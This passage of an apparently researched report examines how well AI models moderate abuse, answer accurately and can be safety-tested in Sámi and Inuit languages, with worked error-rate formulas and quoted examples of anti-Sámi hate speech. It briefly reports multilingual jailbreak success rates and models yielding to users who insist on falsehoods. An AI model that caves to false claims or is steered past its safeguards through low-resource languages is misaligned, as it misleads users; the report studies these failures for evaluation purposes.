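A developer can also translate each message into English and run an English filter on the translation. This needs no labelled examples in the original language, and it improves as translation does. *Omnilingual MT* estimates that its best model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from 440 of 1,560 languages, and meets a higher standard for about 130. These estimates come from Bible passages, which contain little of the slang and wordplay found in online abuse.

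When text is translated before it is filtered, the success rates of the two steps multiply. If the translation preserves abuse 70 percent of the time and the filter catches 90 percent of what is preserved, the system catches 63 percent of the abuse (0.7 × 0.9).

Most messages are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Among 10,000 messages of which 1 percent are abusive, the system catches 63 of the 100 abusive ones. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 63 of its 558 flags are right, or about one in nine. The general formula is:

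share of flags that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the share of messages that are abusive, *c* is the share of abusive messages the filter catches and *f* is its false alarm rate. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Abusive messages (*b*) | Abuse caught (*c*) | False alarm rate (*f*) | Caught per 10,000 | Harmless flagged per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
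|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 5% | 63 | 495 | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 63% | 1% | 63 | 99 | 39% |
| 10% | 63% | 5% | 630 | 450 | 58% |

Perfect translation, in the second row, would catch 27 more abusive messages but would hardly make the filter's flags more trustworthy. Reducing false alarms would improve their trustworthiness far more. Flags would also be right much more often in a hostile discussion group than in a school's chatbot.

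### Abuse of Sámi and Inuit people in other languages

Much of the abuse against Sámi people is in Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish, which filters handle better than Sámi languages. The European Wergeland Centre's *No hate against Sámi people* reports that a third of people in northern Norway have seen hate speech against the Sámi. For the most detailed count, Amnesty International Norge's *Negative holdninger og stereotypier om samer på Facebook* (2023), analysts read 7,598 comments mentioning Sámi topics on the Facebook pages of Norwegian media and politicians. They found negative attitudes or stereotypes in 25 percent and hate speech in about 1 percent. The true share of hate speech was probably higher, because moderators and automatic filters had already removed some comments.

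Word lists miss a lot of abuse, as the hate speech that remained shows. One commenter wanted to wash the Sámi off the streets with fire hoses, and another wrote that they should be glad to be alive, but neither used a slur. In 2019, a Norwegian court convicted a man over several posts, including one in dialect spelling that mocked Sámi dress as a clown costume. NewsInEnglish.no reports that someone compared the president of Norway's Sámi Parliament to a *Joikakake*, a canned meatball whose packaging showed a caricature of a Sámi boy. A filter would need information about the product to recognise the insult.

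Blocking a list of slurs doesn't solve the problem either, because it can also block harmless text. The Norwegian word *lapp* is an old, derogatory name for a Sámi person, but it also means "note" or "patch", and *lappen* is an everyday word for a driving licence. In Danish, *grønlænderstiv*, literally "Greenlander-stiff", means very drunk. A list would need that exact compound, since blocking *grønlænder* would block every mention of Greenlanders. Many Inuit find "Eskimo" offensive, but a training filter that removed every page with the word would also remove much of the older research on their languages.

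Some lists probably lack the local slurs altogether. *NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) tests for harmful language by having Norwegian models complete sentences and counting the completions that appear in HurtLex, a list of offensive words. HurtLex is largely translated from an Italian list, which is unlikely to have included names for the Sámi. The test sentences also begin with words such as "the woman" or "the man", so they wouldn't show what a model writes about Sámi people.

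Language models do better than lists, at least in Norwegian. Amnesty International Norge's analysts had GPT-4 classify comments they had already read. Of every 100 comments, 25 were negative. GPT-4 caught about 19 of these, missed about 6, and wrongly flagged about 13 acceptable comments, so about 59 percent of its flags were correct. These figures match the report's overall accuracy score of 0.67 and imply that GPT-4 flagged 17 percent of the acceptable comments, more than three times the false alarm rate in the example above. It had trouble when people quoted someone else's prejudice, as did the filters in Sabadin and colleagues' test. But stereotypes are harder to classify than threats, and GPT-4 is from 2023, so a current model may do better.

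No comparable count appears to exist for abuse against Inuit. *Greenland, my greenland* (2016) examines a survey of Danish prejudices about Greenlanders and 247 online comments, too few to estimate how common such abuse is. A University of Greenland study covered 197,679 Facebook comments, according to Polar Journal, but its researchers were looking for foreign disinformation.

### Strict filters or human moderators

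The case for strict filtering starts with the harm to the people attacked. In a small community, a threat may come from a neighbor, and the victim can't easily move to another forum in the same language. Abuse also silences people. Many young Sámi told researchers that they had stopped taking part in discussions where they might receive nasty comments. Sabadin and colleagues point to Myanmar and northern Ethiopia, where Facebook's moderation failed to stop incitement in languages its systems served poorly.

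Strict filters can also silence people. If a chatbot keeps rejecting harmless messages in Greenlandic, people will write in Danish instead, making Greenlandic less useful. Overly strict filtering of training data could remove accounts of discrimination along with discriminatory text, so the model would learn less about a central part of Sámi and Inuit history.

In the example above, the filter flags about eight harmless messages for each abusive one. Deleting everything it flags therefore makes sense only if letting one abusive message through does more harm than deleting eight harmless ones. That may be true of death threats, but it is hardly true of rude comments. Holding a message until someone has read it does less harm than deleting it, so a filter that only holds messages can justifiably be set to flag more of them.

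This requires moderators who know the language, but the workload seems manageable. If the example's rates applied to all 197,679 comments in the Greenlandic study, the filter would flag about 11,000. One person could read them in about 92 hours, at half a minute each. The filter would still miss about 730 abusive comments, so users would need a way to report them.

Human moderators would probably make fewer mistakes than current filters. Sabadin and colleagues found that filters were reliably worse than individual native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of filter and language. People also disagree, and the French speakers labelled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless messages as hateful. In the smallest languages, the main difficulty with human moderators is privacy. Skolt Sámi has about 300 speakers, so a moderator will often know the sender or the target, and some people may not want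 to report abuse to a relative.

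## Whether the answers are true

Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots give true answers in a Sámi or Inuit language. Sámi AI Lab, a research group in Guovdageaidnu and Tromsø, describes tests of models' accuracy and cultural knowledge in Sámi as "largely absent" and is developing such a test. Tests in much more widely spoken languages show that strong models get many local facts wrong, usually in good grammar and without any warning.

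### Four kinds of error

Tromsø municipality in northern Norway cited research that an AI tool had made up when it proposed closing schools, according to Digi.no's *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*. The municipality was presumably working in Norwegian, so models can invent sources even in a language they write well.

A chatbot can also garble correct content when it writes in the target language. *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages* (Pirinen and Wiechetek, 2025) describes an example from a test of ChatGPT on Northern Sámi grammar. In a sentence about consultants dealing with manuscripts (*mánusiid*), ChatGPT changed the word to *mánáid*, so the consultants were now dealing with children. ChatGPT was correcting a text, not answering a question, but the same error in an answer would make a true statement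 false.

In the same test, ChatGPT invented words and rules. When a writer had run together the two words of *dáinna lágiin* ("in this way"), ChatGPT replaced them with *dáidnalaččat*, which is not a word. It changed a correct *boaris* ("old") to *boares*, a form that belongs before a noun. It also explained *guorosnaga* as "suddenly", when it means "empty-handed". Outside the Arctic, ALTLab's *AI* (2024) describes a Cree dictionary, apparently AI-made, that mixes real words with letter strings that only look like Cree.

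A chatbot can attribute one people's culture to another. Michael Sherbert, a member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, studies indigenous perspectives on AI at Queen's University in Canada. In Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026), he says a chatbot asked for an Algonquin story might give a similar Cree one without mentioning where it came from. This would create a "pan-Indigenous knowledge" that erases the differences between nations. His example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no documented case of a chatbot confusing two Arctic peoples. It probably happens, though, because much older English writing about the Arctic calls both Inuit and Yupik people "Eskimo" and doesn't always specify which people a custom belongs to.

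### Why a model can know a fact in English and miss it in Sámi

A model can fail at any of three steps when it answers a question in Northern Sámi with a fact it learned in other languages. Suppose it learned from Norwegian and English text that Tromsø has a university hospital, and someone asks in Northern Sámi which hospital there is *Romssas*, "in Tromsø". The model first has to connect *Romssas* with *Romsa*, the Sámi name of the city, and *Romsa* with Tromsø. Then it has to retrieve the fact, and finally it has to put the answer into Sámi with the right endings.

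*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines the first two. The researchers took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. In the strictest version, they removed every mention of certain people, places and things from the Persian text, so the model could only have learned about them in English. When they asked the model about these in Persian, they found very few signs that the facts had carried over. Persian and English have different scripts and almost no words in common, and the same is true of English and Inuktitut written in syllabics. Facts may carry over a little better to Northern Sámi because it uses Latin letters and many of its speakers' institutions and towns also have Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish names.

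The last step can fail even when the first two succeed. *PolyFact* (2026) tracks how highly a model ranks possible answers from layer to layer. For a question in Spanish, the model ranked the English word *London* near the top but never raised *Londres* high enough to write it. Extra training that rewarded consistent answers across languages reduced the problem. This step should be even harder in Greenlandic, because the model also has to produce the right form of the word.

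Users have trouble noticing false answers because models learn grammar sooner than facts. Every Greenlandic sentence in the training text helps teach a model the language's grammar, while a particular fact about Greenland may appear in only one sentence, or in none. People tend to take good grammar as a sign that a writer knows the subject, so they may believe a chatbot's false answer because it is well written.

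Many Sámi speakers had little schooling in the written language, so they may miss bad grammar that would make a fluent reader suspicious of an answer. Pirinen and Wiechetek point out that good speakers are not always confident writers. They also found no pattern in ChatGPT's errors, so users can't learn which kinds of answer to distrust.

### From word lists to local knowledge

*Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?* (Nguyen and Anderson, 2023) provided the first broad evidence. It tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the words for eye, fire, sun, moon and water in 1,419 language varieties. In 1,272 of them, GPT-3 got none of the five right. It often gave a word from a different language, such as the Portuguese *lua* when asked for "moon" in Hawaiian. In 40 cases, when given a real word, it responded that the word did not exist.

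GPT-3 also translated its own words back into English. The counts add up to 366 correct words, but 1,530 words came back with the intended meaning. Anyone who checked the translations this way would have accepted at least 1,164 wrong words. GPT-3 is obsolete, and its score doesn't indicate how well current chatbots do. The check is still unreliable, because a model that wrongly associates a word with "moon" will make the same mistake in both directions.

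By 2026, strong models could write well enough in many languages for researchers to test their factual accuracy about the places where those languages are spoken. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, on subjects such as history, customs and idioms. Each question has one short answer that can be checked. The researchers asked each of 21 models every question five times. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent.

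| Model | Correct | No definite answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 |

When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 96 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Most models were also overconfident. When they put their confidence above 90 percent, they were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time.

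These error rates are higher than a user would see on everyday questions, because the question writers revised or replaced many items that models found easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the answers, including its own, which makes its first place less certain. Newer models have come out since. But all 11 languages have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text, so the same models are unlikely to know more about Inari Sámi customs than about Thai ones.

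Nearly half of the wrong answers misidentified a practice, belief or symbol. This resembles the error Sherbert warns about, but Chen and colleagues didn't count how many of these answers described a neighboring people's custom.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) scored models' language and knowledge separately in Igbo, a Nigerian language with about 30 million speakers. Eight models answered 296 multiple-choice questions, built from community sources, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. For 59 of the questions, the models also had to explain the answer in their own words, and a native-speaking linguist gave each explanation 0 to 2 points for its language and 0 to 2 for the accuracy of its cultural content.

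Four middle-ranking models scored between 1.74 and 2 for language, averaged over English and Igbo prompts, but only about 0.1 for accuracy. Multiple-choice results showed almost none of this inaccuracy. On the same questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, the figures were 97 and 26 percent. A multiple-choice test in Northern Sámi would be easy to grade, but it could make a model look far more knowledgeable than it is.

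For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy was not significantly lower, statistically, in Igbo than in English. It was already close to zero in English, so it had little room to fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher in Igbo. Only one person graded the explanations, and the models are now old, but the gap between language and knowledge is far too large to be the result of one strict grader.

The Igbo results and the Persian experiment show different problems, and both probably occur in the Arctic. A model can almost certainly state in English how much paracetamol an adult may take, but it may fail to retrieve or express this in Greenlandic. Its training text may contain hardly anything, in any language, about how a family in East Greenland names a child after a dead relative. Improving the model's Greenlandic would help with the paracetamol question but not with the naming question, for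 which someone has to write down the answer and agree to let a developer use it.

### The invented journalist from Nunavut

In late summer 2026, a colleague at another organisation told the newspaper Nunatsiaq News about a website called We-News. Lafontaine reported in *‘The theft is blatant’* that the site publishes reworked stories from real newsrooms under the names of 121 AI "correspondents". One of them was its invented Nunavut correspondent, Leah Qammaniq, whom the site described as an Inuk journalist raised in the North with a "warm, precise, and deeply local" style. Her stories came from CBC North, Nunavut News and Nunatsiaq News itself.

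A Hong Kong company, AZ Medias Ltd, owns the site. Lafontaine's email to its contact address bounced, and the listed publisher did not reply. The site discloses its use of AI, but Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University, said readers have to look in the small print for this. The site also claims that several sources confirm every story before publication. It appears to earn money from Google ads, according to Nunatsiaq News' *‘News’ site forces journalists to face future with AI* (2026).

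The case is weaker evidence about false answers than it may seem. None of the coverage mentions any text in Inuktitut, and the quoted material is in English. The one factual error Lafontaine documented was in an AI-generated picture of the Kivalliq Games, a regional sports event. The picture apparently showed the games outdoors, although only the walrus pull took place outside. Nobody seems to have compared the rewritten articles with the originals line by line, so it is unknown how many errors the rewriting introduced.

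The site was clearly wrong about who was reporting. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) describes two more invented indigenous journalists, one of them "a member of Yukon First Nation". No nation has that name. The Yukon has 14 First Nations, and the biography merges them into one, as Sherbert feared.

Such a site could also mislead other AI systems. A chatbot that searches the web for news from Nunavut might find a rewritten article by a supposed Inuk reporter and treat it as local confirmation of the original, although both are based on one newsroom's reporting. If the rewrite introduced an error, the chatbot might repeat it.

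AI-generated images can cause similar confusion. Some showing a planned Inuit university in Arviat, a few with obvious misspellings, spread on social media, and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national Inuit organisation, had to explain that they were not based on any official plans (Koblensky Varela, *AI renderings of Inuit Nunangat University circulating online not legitimate*).

### Health, emergencies and the law

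Health services in the Arctic need language tools. At a United Nations side event in April 2026, Maren Benedicte Storslett of Norway's Sámi Parliament said that AI could help where too few people have the language skills, provided its data is accurate (*Side event for Permanent Forum 2026*). Sámi AI Lab is working on AI tools that would let clinicians who don't speak Sámi give patients cognitive and mental health tests in Sámi.

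Accuracy matters in a memory test because an error can look like a symptom. If a tool garbles a question, a healthy elder may give a confused answer, and the clinician can't tell that the question was at fault. A speaker of the language would have to check every question in advance, which is feasible for a fixed test but not for a chatbot that answers whatever patients ask.

The Nunavut government hired Inuktitut speakers to check Microsoft's translation tool while the company was developing it, according to Up Here. People welcomed the tool partly because it could help in health care. Checks during development show how good a tool is on average, but a nurse using it still can't tell whether a particular sentence has been translated correctly.

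The best-documented failure of emergency information in the Arctic probably didn't involve AI. After a typhoon damaged villages in western Alaska in 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company to translate its instructions for getting aid. The magazine High Country News reports that the translation used real Yup'ik words in an order that made no sense. One passage read, "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny." *FEMA fires group for nonsensical Alaska Native translations* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2023) reports that a document meant for Alaskans was in Inuktitut, a Canadian language. The linguist Gary Holton traced many of the words to an old Russian collection of Yupik texts, according to *Skinny polar bears FEMA aid instructions confound Alaska Natives* (The Christian Science Monitor).

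FEMA staff could not tell that the translations were wrong because the text looked like Yup'ik, but journalists at the local radio station KYUK could. By then the translations were already late, at one point by almost two weeks, High Country News found. Nearly half the people in the affected region, about 10,000, learn Central Yup'ik before English. A chatbot would produce similar text in seconds, which would help if the text were right but would spread nonsense faster if it were wrong.

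FEMA now uses only Alaska-based companies for these languages and requires a second review of each translation. When another typhoon hit in October 2025, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators began contacting Yup'ik speakers. FEMA declined to say whether it planned to hire the company and did not directly answer a question about whether it had a policy on AI.

Some emergency messages can't be translated word for word. Dana Tizya-Tramm, a former chief of the Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation, told Up Here that the nation's language has no words for north, east, south and west. Speakers give directions by the way the rivers flow. To translate "leave the village and go north", a model would have to know the local rivers, and a model that doesn't know them may well invent a word.

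Legal questions pose a different problem, because the language of a question may not show which country's law applies. A correct answer about Northern Sámi speakers' right to use their language with the authorities in Norway can be false in Sweden or Finland. A model's training data probably covers one of these countries far more than the others. A chatbot could easily avoid many of these errors by asking which country the user lives in.

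### Retrieval, majority languages and admitting ignorance

Developers often try to reduce false answers with retrieval. The system searches a set of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. In MSQA, web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a small Chinese model by only four to five percentage points, and left DeepSeek V3.2 at 18.5 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute these weak results to searches that often missed obscure local sources and to models that misused what the searches found.

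Models can also make errors when they are given a passage that contains the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia passages with questions about them. Excluding the smallest model, 1 to 3 percent of the English answers contained something that the passage didn't support, compared with 8 to 13 percent in Danish and 18 to 27 percent in Icelandic. A program checked the answers, and it may wrongly flag more answers in smaller languages. Even so, models are unlikely to do better in Greenlandic than in Icelandic, which has several times as many speakers and far more text.

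*MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading test in 306 languages, shows a similar spread of scores. One Mistral model scored 78 percent in Afrikaans, 53 percent in Southern Altai (a Turkic language of Siberia) and 21 percent in Amharic.

Retrieval should work better if the chatbot shows the original human-written passage instead of rewording it. This is practical in Greenland because so much official text there exists in both Danish and Greenlandic. The system could search the Danish text and display the matching Greenlandic page, so the model would not have to write any Greenlandic. The method can't answer questions that no document covers, and it depends on keeping sites like We-News out of the collection.

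When a chatbot does have to write in Sámi, software could at least catch invented words. Pirinen and Wiechetek suggest connecting language models to the rule-based tools that linguists have already built. Such a tool would flag *dáidnalaččat* because no rule produces it. It would probably miss *mánáid*, a real word used in the wrong place, and would flag some foreign names by mistake.

A second remedy is to translate the question into a majority language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. The evidence for this is mixed. In one MSQA comparison, translating questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, retrieval in the original language raised it to 25.9, and doing both gave 25.8. Translation into English can't help much if the facts aren't available in English, and Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for fewer than 5 percent of the non-English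 questions. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), the GPT and Gemini models did better in the original languages, which included Chinese and Korean.

A model has much more to gain from working in English when a question is in Inuktitut than when it is in a language the model handles well, especially if the question is a general one about medicine or science. For local questions, Danish or Norwegian is probably a better intermediate language than English because more has been written in them about Greenland and Sápmi, the Sámi homeland. But a question translated from Greenlandic into Danish can lose its connection with Greenland, and a woman in Nuuk who asks about taxes may get the rules that apply in Copenhagen. Greenland sets its own taxes and runs its own health service, so the system should include the location in the translated question.

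The third remedy is for the model to admit that it doesn't know. Models can evidently do this more often. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the table, the share of questions to which the model gave no definite answer rose by 21 points. Wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, but correct answers also fell, by 8.6. The models may differ in other ways too, but admitting ignorance more often seems to remove roughly two correct answers for every three wrong ones.

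Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer count as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*:

value = share correct − c × share wrong

If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, the cautious Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on the MSQA questions when *c* is above 0.7. It beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, which knows more, only when *c* is above 3.6. But the value of Opus falls below zero at 1.8 and that of Gemini at 2.3. When a wrong answer is harmful enough for Opus to beat Gemini, as it could be with a dose of medicine, a user facing questions this hard would be better off asking neither.

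Most models in MSQA were highly confident when they were wrong, so developers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to hide. In the smallest languages, it may be safer for the chatbot to always answer questions about doses, evacuation or legal deadlines with a text that a speaker has checked, or with the phone number of someone who can answer. In Skolt Sámi, even a few dozen such texts would be useful, and one person could check them in a few days.

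## How to test a model when few people can read its answers

Four fluent speakers could run a first safety test of three chatbots in Northern Sámi in about 160 hours of work in total. Researchers usually avoid this work by using machine translation and having another language model grade the answers. Both shortcuts need software that handles the language well, so errors in Sámi and Inuit languages can make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

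### The steps of a test

A tester has to write the questions, translate them, collect the model's answers, grade them and estimate the error in the result. The usual method for testing many languages at once doesn't need anyone who can read them. Wang and colleagues, in their study of refusals, machine-translated English requests, translated the answers back into English and graded them with WildGuard, an English-only filter.

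Translating answers back into English can hide what a user would see. Translation programs tend to produce fluent English even when the source text is broken, so a meaningless answer in Northern Sámi might come out as a clear refusal or set of instructions.

Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), from the Simula research laboratory in Oslo, measured this effect on a Norwegian safety test scored from 0 to 100. A single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. The average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points away, but this understates the error because those nine runs were among the ten. If the runs vary independently, the average of ten runs would typically be nearly 3 points away from the model's long-run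 average.

### Translated and native questions

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce test questions, but a model can look safe because it doesn't understand them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, the rate of harmful answers was 59.8 percent with machine-translated requests and 75.8 percent with human testers. Bad translation alone could explain the gap if it made about one request in five harmless, but human testers can also rephrase a request when the model refuses. Translation was probably not the only cause, because the gap was 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the translations were poor, compared with an average of 16. Results also varied between translators of the same language.

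Mistranslation would probably distort a Northern Sámi test more, given how poorly most open models translated the language for Sälevä and Lignos.

Human translators avoid most of these errors and can change details that make no sense locally. In *TryggLLM*, Touileb, Pedersen and Haugen (2026) translated two English safety tests into Norwegian by hand and adapted them to Norway. Four native speakers took part, two for each of the written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. The researchers also graded the answers by hand and found 18 to 48 percent of them unsafe, depending on the model.

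Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, describe a way to save translators some time. They prepared 100 everyday questions in 20 language versions, of which Icelandic had the fewest speakers. The English originals had placeholders for local details, and four language models each produced a local version. A program discarded versions that differed too much from Google's translation and selected one of the rest, which people then corrected. This would work less well in Inuktitut, where Google's translation is doubtful. Correcting a bad sentence can also take longer than writing a new one.

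Questions originally written in the language being tested can cover what an English test leaves out, such as reindeer theft or scams aimed at Greenlanders. They also avoid the stiff wording of translations. The Norwegian test collection NorEval uses native material for this reason, according to the Language Technology Group's *NorEval dashboard*. For factual tests, *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 10,000 questions with answers by native speakers, including some about Norway and some about common falsehoods.

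A native question has no English counterpart, which testers need to calculate a refusal gap. Gautam and colleagues found that Qwen models scored 20 to 45 points higher on English scenarios than on Norwegian ones, while Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points lower. The English and Norwegian scenarios covered different situations, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from language and how much from content. The person who writes a question in Northern Sámi can avoid this problem by also translating it into English. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a safety test in 12 languages, combines native, translated and culturally adapted material, but it doesn't include Norwegian.

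### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a human reader. It can grade thousands of answers quickly and cheaply. In English, strong judges agree with people more than 80 percent of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

That survey covers 33 papers that used model judges in low-resource languages or in multilingual research. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human grades or reference answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the judge least needs checking. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those eight used a judge to grade answers in low-resource languages. None of the 33 papers covers any indigenous language of the Americas, including the Inuit languages.

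One of the papers, by Fu and Liu, measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages. It used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.3. For a judge choosing between two equally common grades, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a kappa of 0.3 would mean agreement in 65 percent of cases. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and using a larger model did not directly improve it. Another paper found that GPT-4 tended to give higher grades than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A test in Inuktitut syllabics would involve both a lower-resource language and a non-Latin script.

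Models used as judges also tend to favor their own writing. Few models can write Greenlandic, so the best available judge may well be one of the models under test. Akinode and colleagues warn about using model judges in African languages, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* concludes that such judges can't yet replace native speakers.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

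If the tester knows how often a judge is wrong, a formula can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For refusals, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as not being refusals. Suppose the judge reports a refusal rate of 30 percent, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8:

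(0.30 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20

The true refusal rate is 20 percent. Counting 1,000 answers gives the same result. Of 200 real refusals, the judge recognises 140. It also mislabels 160 of the other 800 answers as refusals, which makes 300 in all. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from this relationship:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

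Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded in the same language. If they used values of 0.95 from an English test, the corrected rate would be 28 percent instead of 20.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is only 0.1, so a chance difference of 3 points in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 30.

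With so few graders, a weak judge may not be worth using. Suppose people grade 100 randomly chosen answers and find 20 refusals, and the judge from the example grades another 400. The corrected rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 points, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. The 100 human grades alone give a margin of about 8 points. Even a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce that margin only to about 7 points.

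A safer method starts with the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other answers − judge's rate in sample)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human result.

### How many questions are enough

Even perfect grading leaves the error that comes from asking a limited number of questions. For a rate *p* measured with *n* questions, the 95 percent margin is approximately:

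margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The last column of the table shows how high the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be if the test found none.

| Questions | Margin at a rate of 30% | Highest plausible rate after no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 15 points | 8% |
| 100 | 9 points | 3% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 0.7% |

With 36 questions, a measured refusal rate of 30 percent could mean a true rate anywhere from 15 to 45 percent. Asking each question ten times gives less precision than asking 360 different questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. That range also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people might ask. Testers usually pick them by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger.

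### Simula's tests in Norwegian

The closest example to a Sámi test may be Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*, which compared five models in 2026 on 36 scenarios in areas such as health care, law and public services. The models included Borealis 4B, from the National Library of Norway, and GPT-5 as a reference. Some of the smaller models had high scores for language understanding but the most critical safety failures, which Simula calls the "Understanding Paradox". Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result would fit with language ability improving faster than safety behavior.

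The evaluation apparently did not include Sámi. Simula's descriptions of it don't mention the language, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry entry for the software, *SimpleAudit* (2026), lists only Norwegian and English.

SimpleAudit, which Simula built for such tests, uses language models in three roles. An auditor plays the user and writes several messages for each scenario, the target model answers, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a pass. The program averages the grades and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. A model that passes half the scenarios and fails critically in the other half scores 50, the same as a model with a moderate fault in every scenario, so Simula reports the share of critical failures separately.

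Gautam and colleagues used the tool to compare Borealis with Gemma 3, the Google model it is based on. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7, with critical failures in 15.3 percent of results, and Gemma scored 37.6, with critical failures in 22.8 percent. But Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma in the scenarios about language. A municipality choosing between them would need to know which kind of failure matters most.

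The study also tested how well smaller models work as judges. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44 percent of the severe failures as minor or as passes, while the two largest did so for about 10 percent. GPT-5 decided which failures were severe, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. In Sámi, the same check would miss any error that GPT-5 and the smaller judge both made.

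One of Simula's checks needs no human graders. It compares ordinary models with copies altered to stop refusing. With the better judges and auditors, a run of the ordinary model had an 89 to 100 percent chance of scoring higher than a run of its altered copy. If a test in Northern Sámi gave both versions similar scores, the test might be faulty, or the ordinary model might refuse so little in Sámi that it behaves much like its altered copy.

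The auditor model would also need to write good Sámi. Simula's *SimpleAudit* page shows that a tester can set the language of the auditor's messages, but a model with poor Sámi would still write garbled ones. SimulaMet's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* explains that a very capable auditor can also make testing harder, because it can push every model's score towards zero and hide the differences between them.

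Tests are more realistic when each conversation has several messages. Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, published in August 2026, tested 21 models this way. Even the strongest open model failed critically in about one in five responses under sustained pressure, and models often abandoned answers that were initially correct. Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than Gemma in Norwegian health scenarios, but the two largest were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who insisted on something false. Michael Riegler, who led the work, suspects that the Norwegian training made them both more fluent and more accommodating. Developers who train a model on Sámi conversations should test for the same effect.

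### The Sámi Understanding Benchmark

Sámi AI Lab is developing a test called the Sámi Understanding Benchmark. The test is part of a master's project, and no questions or scores appear to have been published yet. The lab wants such tests to assess models before anyone uses them in the community. It also worked with the research group TartuNLP to add Northern Sámi to the WMT26 translation contest.

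The lab's description of the benchmark covers language, culture and traditional knowledge, but not refusals or abuse. It could therefore supply part of a factual test, but someone would still have to write the rest of a safety test.

### A first test for Northern Sámi

A first test could compare a leading commercial chatbot, a cheaper one from the same company and one built on NorMistral-11B, which Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) trained partly on Northern Sámi. A Borealis model might be another candidate, since Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) mentions models for Sámi in the series.

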